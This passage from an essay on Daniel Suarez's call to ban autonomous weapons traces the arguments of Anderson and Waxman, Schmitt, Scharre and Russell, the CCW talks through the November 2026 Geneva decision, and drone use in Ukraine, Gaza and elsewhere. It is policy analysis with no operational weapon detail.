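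They also expected the states most likely to build such weapons to be the least interested in a treaty. Someone, perhaps in China or Russia, would probably build and sell a weapon that shot at anyone who was firing and ignored nearby civilians. Such a weapon is much easier to make than a lawful one. The United States and its allies might then need faster and more autonomous defences against it. Finally, a ban might lead to more deaths if autonomous weapons turned out to be more precise than the alternatives, and a ban that covered research would prevent anyone from finding out whether they were.

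Anderson and Waxman wanted rules to develop from what states do. They proposed that the United States set its own standards, explain them openly despite its habit of secrecy, and discuss them with other countries until common expectations formed. Early weapons could follow simple rules, such as never firing when a person is within a set distance of the target.

Anderson and Waxman are right that autonomy is hard to define, but laws often set limits on things that vary by degree. A treaty could, for example, require a person to approve each human target without defining autonomy in general. Their alternative has the same weakness as a ban, because a government that would break a treaty can ignore an informal standard even more easily. They hoped that shared standards would put diplomatic pressure on governments not to build unlawful weapons. Goose relied on the same pressure when he argued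 that a ban would stigmatise the weapons and influence even countries that had not joined. He thought that rules allowing the weapons only in certain places would not be followed in the heat of battle.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

Goose's best example of a ban in advance was the 1995 CCW protocol on lasers that permanently blind people. He wrote that the United States and others opposed it at first, but that states came to see their armies would be better off if nobody had the weapons. In his TED talk, Suarez instead cited the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which he said had largely worked.

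Schmitt thought states gave up very little by accepting the laser ban, because a laser that blinds temporarily can usually serve the same military purpose. The obvious substitute for an autonomous weapon is a remotely piloted one, but it works poorly where an enemy can jam the radio link or events move too fast for a pilot.

Another article in Communications of the ACM added that blinding lasers were fairly easy to define, and that investigators could prove their use afterwards. Autonomy, by contrast, is a set of features that a manufacturer can add to almost any weapon, and users are likely to hide it. Permanent eye injuries are evidence of a laser, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. According to a reader's letter in the magazine, its editor, Moshe Vardi, thought it nearly impossible to determine the cause of lethal actions on the battlefield.

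The laser protocol shows that states can ban a weapon before anyone uses it widely. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up a militarily valuable weapon, or that anyone could catch a state that cheated. Anderson and Waxman acknowledged a better precedent for states giving up a valuable weapon, the ban on poison gas, which had survived in various forms and with considerable effect through the twentieth century.

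### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, an executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge, and boasts that $25 million would buy enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to kill members of Congress and student activists. Campaigners showed the film at the Geneva talks that month. Its cheap drones, political victims and unidentified attackers resemble what Suarez had described five years earlier.

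Paul Scharre answered it in December in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, and had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. At the 2016 Geneva meeting, CNAS had already argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that banning weapons because of the limits of current technology made little sense, since technology improves.

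Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch small drones, and that even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, or that terrorists could obtain them and organise attacks on that scale. He argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude versions, and that it might not even cover the drones in the film, because they pick out their victims fairly precisely.

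Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018. They still thought autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person can launch as many as they can afford. They said history contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would not work, and called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

The dispute was mostly about killing thousands of people at once. Scharre's points about defences and mass production are strong for attacks on that scale, but weaker for the murder of a few chosen people, which takes only a few drones. Wire can protect a building whose owner expects an attack, but not an activist walking down the street. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram explosive charge on a model of a head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. The targeted repression Suarez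 fears would require only a few such killings, a smaller version of the film's scenario.

### The American papers and later defences

The US government brought the humanitarian argument to the Geneva talks in March 2018. In 2017 it had said, in a paper that the Department of Defense publishes, that the laws of war were a robust framework for regulating all weapons. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) looked for possible benefits in what armed forces were already doing. The United States (2019) said that the technology could also help investigate possible violations and locate unexploded ammunition.

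A US statement at the talks, *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), listed five ways to reduce the risk to civilians:

- building munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
- making forces more aware of civilians nearby
- improving estimates of an attack's effects
- automating the identification, selection and attack of targets
- reducing the need to fire immediately in self-defence

Only the fourth item on the list clearly requires a machine to choose a target and attack it. An army could have most of the others while a person still approved every strike, so the list is a better argument for military software than for autonomous weapons. Goose had already accepted in 2015 that greater autonomy could have humanitarian benefits, but he objected to letting a machine make the decision to kill.

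The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has continued Arkin's argument. In 2023 he argued that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and thinks rationally under fire. The scholars Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic and Bo thought him too optimistic about technology. His reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), defends the weapons' potential and his comparison of people with machines, and discusses how the two might work together. His argument puts more of the burden on campaigners to show that real soldiers would do better. Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes on military ethics, claims that some autonomous weapons can already reliably distinguish military targets from protected people and objects. If so, the argument that machines cannot tell them apart no longer supports a ban on every autonomous weapon.

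### Obedient weapons and rivals who cheat

Better accuracy does not answer Suarez's fear of what a government could do with weapons that work. Schmitt thought someone would probably develop software for autonomous strikes on particular people, and counted this in the weapons' favour because it would make them more precise. A government could use the same software to hunt its critics. Existing law does not remove the danger either. The laws of war apply only in armed conflict, and although a government that kills its opponents in peacetime is already breaking human rights law, Suarez worried that it would get away with it.

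Schmitt responded to the passage in *Losing Humanity* about dictators whose robots would never turn on them. He argued that emotions also drive people to massacre, and cited Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. This is a good answer to the claim that human feeling generally protects civilians, but a weak one to Suarez and Malinowski, whose argument requires only that enough soldiers refuse at the decisive moment. The robots Arkin describes might refuse an unlawful order or report a soldier's crime, but a dictator would buy robots without those features.

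Anderson and Waxman came closer to an objection in principle. Suarez wanted leaders to need the consent of the people who fight. Anderson and Waxman rejected the related argument that safer weapons make war too easy to start. They wrote that restraining leaders by denying protection to soldiers and civilians treats them as hostages, and that force is sometimes necessary to stop aggression or atrocities. Their argument is persuasive when an army is defending its country from invasion, but it does not apply when a ruler sends robots against a crowd, because in that case soldiers' reluctance to attack would have protected the civilians.

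The possibility that rivals would ignore a ban is a much harder problem for Suarez, because he too expected autocracies and criminals to automate war whatever democracies did. Anderson and Waxman concluded that democracies should keep developing the technology and try to shape the rules, but Suarez thought owning the weapons would protect nobody.

His answer works best for small drones sent in secret, because an arsenal cannot deter an unknown attacker. In an open war between states, each side knows its attacker, and missiles and aircraft may move too fast for a person to direct every shot. A country that insisted on a human decision could lose to one that did not. Human Rights Watch's exception for automatic rocket defences would not help a fighter aircraft against a faster autonomous one.

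Secret attacks also weaken the stigma that Goose relied on, because it is hard to condemn a government for breaking the ban if nobody can prove which one did. A treaty could still restrict open manufacture and sales, which are harder to hide than a single attack, and so leave fewer finished designs to steal. Anderson and Waxman thought that American restraint would achieve little, because other states were developing the same technology and civilian industry was spreading it. They were probably right about software that steers a drone or recognises a face. A treaty would have more effect on complete weapons that an army has tested and a factory can mass-produce.

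## From the first UN talks in 2014 to the Geneva decision of November 2026

### The Geneva talks from 2014 to 2025

States first met to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014, a year after Heyns presented his report. They held further informal expert meetings in 2015 and 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At its first meeting, in November 2017, the group agreed that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for what they deploy.

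In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, which included both points and added that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles did not prohibit anything. At the group's 2020 meeting Sri Lanka said they were not sufficient as a set of rules, and Algeria called them "not an end in themselves", according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the official wording published by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group could therefore draft the contents of a treaty without anyone agreeing that there would be one. Its Dutch chair wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it from session to session.

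Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A second, in December 2024, passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions and led to a meeting in New York in May 2025. There the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated their call for a binding treaty by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Another resolution in 2025 had the support of 156 states. The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of these resolutions started any.

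### How one state can block a treaty

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so in practice a single party can block any decision, including one about an agenda, a guest or the wording of a text. In November 2023 Russia objected to observers attending, and the parties had to hold their whole annual meeting informally, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* describes. The rule has one advantage for supporters of a ban, because any treaty adopted under it would have the consent of Russia and the United States, whose absence would weaken a treaty made elsewhere.

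The expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026. Its final report describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The group removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the text's legal scope from international law as a whole to the laws of war.

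The last of these cuts matters most for Suarez's argument, because a treaty limited to the laws of war would not cover the use he feared most, attacks on protesters in peacetime. Even without the cut, the CCW would be poorly suited to dealing with such attacks, because its first article excludes riots and other internal disturbances. The parties could give a new protocol a wider scope, but they would need consensus for that too.

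### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties had to decide at the Review Conference what to do with the experts' text. The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

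The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, American officials argued that states could adopt and update voluntary rules more quickly as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. They also said nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate, which was Schmitt's argument in 2013, and repeated their claim from 2018 that autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians. The point about speed is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a proposal for five more years of expert work.

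Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The parties never adopted an agenda and met informally all week. Besides Russia and the United States, the countries resisting binding rules included Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, according to two European diplomats cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

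The most detailed account of the bargaining is by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), he describes how the proposed task for the next two years became weaker:

| Stage | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
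| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the hallways said its chief negotiator claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat explained afterwards that the supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 in the morning, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

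A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a binding treaty, as it did after the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The 2026 decision is weak because it leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and whether it must prohibit anything. Russia or the United States can also veto the result in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

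Supporters have two ways around the veto. One is Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party can propose a new protocol and the UN must call a conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route if consensus failed. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore start negotiations, though Russia could still claim a right to block the result.

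The other way is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties did. Rauf thought a similar process for autonomous weapons would depend on how the next two years go. Such a treaty could be much stricter, but the countries that objected in Geneva would probably stay out. It would then have to rely on the stigma Goose described in 2015.

### How many states support a treaty

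Stop Killer Robots published several counts of supporters in 2026, and they measure different things. It counts 130 states as supporting a binding treaty. Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project, explains in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that this is the number of states that have expressed general support since its monitoring began. Not all of them can be parties to the CCW, because it has only 128 parties and some of those oppose a treaty.

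Halfway through the Review Conference, the Campaign announced a smaller number in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots). The count covered one conference of one convention, so it probably left out countries that do not belong to the CCW or had backed a treaty only elsewhere. The difference does not mean that 32 countries changed their minds. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) similarly put the number in favour at around 100.

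A third count is more useful for judging what could happen next. By 4 September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, more than the 65 needed to call a conference under Article 8. However, the states said this before the group weakened the text at the end of its last session.

Support was also lower among the most active countries. Automated Decision Research found that of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the group's March 2026 meeting, 13 supported a binding treaty, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

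### What the Campaign wants now

In 2013 the Campaign and Suarez both asked for a complete ban. The Campaign now wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or work without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. An autonomous weapon that attacks only tanks or missiles could therefore be legal if a person kept enough control over where, when and against what it was used. Suarez's proposed ban on developing and deploying killer robots made no such distinction.

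The new demand is closer to the treaty Suarez described to Rieger in 2012, which would explicitly restrict the use of robotic weapons against individual citizens. A rule against targeting people would do that and protect enemy soldiers as well. It is also easier to defend against the critics. Schmitt's example of a lawful autonomous weapon was one that attacks tanks in an empty desert, and the Campaign would now regulate such a weapon, not necessarily ban it. But the Campaign complained in August 2026 that, in the experts' text, states had not even addressed weapons that target people.

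Human Rights Watch has also moved towards Suarez's political concerns. It published *A Hazard to Human Rights* with Harvard's law clinic in April 2025. *Losing Humanity* had concentrated on war, but the new report expects governments to use autonomous weapons in policing and border control too. It examines the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, and argues that fear of the weapons could keep people from protesting and that developing and using them could involve mass surveillance.

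Human Rights Watch's reasoning still differs from Suarez's. Much of its case is that the weapons would make bad decisions. In Edwards's summary, they could misidentify people, discriminate against vulnerable groups and leave nobody accountable. Suarez feared that a government's weapons would find exactly the organisers it was looking for. The argument about protest covers part of that fear, because people may stay at home whether or not the weapons are accurate. Human Rights Watch did not adopt his larger claim that democracy depends on rulers needing many people to fight for them.

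### American policy after 2012

Suarez had hoped that the United States would make Directive 3000.09 permanent and use it as a basis for a treaty. The Defense Department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review of weapons outside the permitted categories. It also added references to its ethical principles for artificial intelligence and created a working group to advise the officials who review the weapons. The directive was still in force in the summer of 2026, and people still disagreed about its terms. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the department should update its definitions instead of replacing them.

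The Senate Armed Services Committee came close to Suarez's request in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defence bill would write the review process into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department could then no longer abolish the process by itself. The draft would also require that:

- operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it
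- the weapon keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- the department tests it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts
- the department records failures and near misses in a central database

These rules are more specific than the directive, and the records would help investigators in the way Heyns had hoped. The draft would also forbid using autonomy or artificial intelligence in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it would not ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft becomes law only if both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it.

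The committee also recommended a military command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc. The United States has thus kept the directive as a procedure for approving weapons it increasingly intends to use, not as a step towards a ban.

### Suarez after 2013

In his later novels Suarez turned mainly to other technologies. *Influx* (2014) is about a secret agency that suppresses inventions, *Change Agent* (2017) is about gene editing, and *Delta-v* (2019) and *Critical Mass* (2023) are about mining and building in space. He gave an interview on 12 November 2026, four days before the Review Conference opened, but only members can access the recording. The TED talk is still his best-known statement on autonomous weapons, and the ban he proposed there is the one to compare with later events.

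### Jamming and human control in Ukraine

Of the three pressures Suarez described in the talk, jamming is the one best supported by evidence from the war in Ukraine. Both sides jam the radio links of small drones on a huge scale, and manufacturers have responded with software that takes over near the end of a flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen and the software tracks it by its appearance, so the drone can hit it even after the link fails.

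In that arrangement a person has still chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon as Suarez and the Campaign use the term. Since 2024 both armies have also flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control throughout. Suarez was right about the pressure from jamming, but he assumed too quickly that it could lead only to machines choosing their own targets.

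Some weapons have probably crossed that line. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones in 2020 that were programmed to attack without a data link, although it did not confirm that the drones had killed anyone. Stop Killer Robots said in August 2026 that armies were deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press in November that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few cases but were not yet widespread, according to ABC News. NPR reported that people still controlled the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though very remotely.

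Remotely piloted drones have done much of the damage that Suarez expected from autonomous ones. The UN attributed 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that drones caused most of a year's casualties in Ukraine. But Russia and Ukraine have both needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, including many drone pilots and technicians. Cheap drones have not yet enabled a government to fight a major war with only a few people, which was the change Suarez thought would threaten democracy.

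His warning about personal data has more support. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, partly from data about their contacts. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target. If the officers were right, software chose whom to consider. A ban on autonomous weapons might not cover that system, because a person formally approved each strike.

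### Attacks without a known sender

Suarez's anonymous war has happened on a small scale. In January 2018 thirteen home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia captured several of them and said they had come from rebel territory, but it also hinted at American help. The Pentagon replied that anyone could buy the technology on the open market. This closely resembled the captured-drone case Suarez had described to Rieger. In November 2021 explosive drones hit the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who survived. No group claimed the attack, but militias close to Iran were suspected.

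Neither attack required drones that chose their own targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented either one. The drones in Syria flew to coordinates entered in advance. The attackers could deny responsibility because the parts were cheap and no pilot was nearby.

Wreckage has also proved more useful than Suarez expected when the weapon was advanced. After drones and missiles struck Saudi oil plants in September 2019, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, but UN investigators identified parts of Iranian origin. Iran denied any role. Such evidence may show who made a weapon but not who launched it, though that still leaves few suspects. In 2012, GAO had expected sophisticated drones to be easier to trace than home-made ones. That difference may shrink. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy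 or build some autonomous weapons.

### Remote identification

Governments have adopted part of Suarez's plan for civilian drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule on remote identification in January 2021 and began enforcing it fully in March 2024. Most drones that require registration must now broadcast an identity number, their position and speed, and the position of the controller or take-off point. People nearby can receive the signal on a phone. The European Union has had similar rules since January 2024.

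This is nearly the broadcast that Suarez described to Rieger in 2012, with two differences. He wanted anyone to be able to look up a drone's owner, but only the FAA and other authorities can match an American drone's number to a name, which protects owners from some of the surveillance his public map would have allowed. The FAA also does not require the cryptographic signature he added to his plan in 2013, so an attacker can broadcast a false identity.

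An attacker can also fly a drone that broadcasts nothing, and few cities have the network of sensors and civic drones that Suarez wanted for finding such machines. In September 2025, more than a year and a half after the European rules came into force, reports of unidentified drones closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours, and the Danish police could not find an operator at the time.
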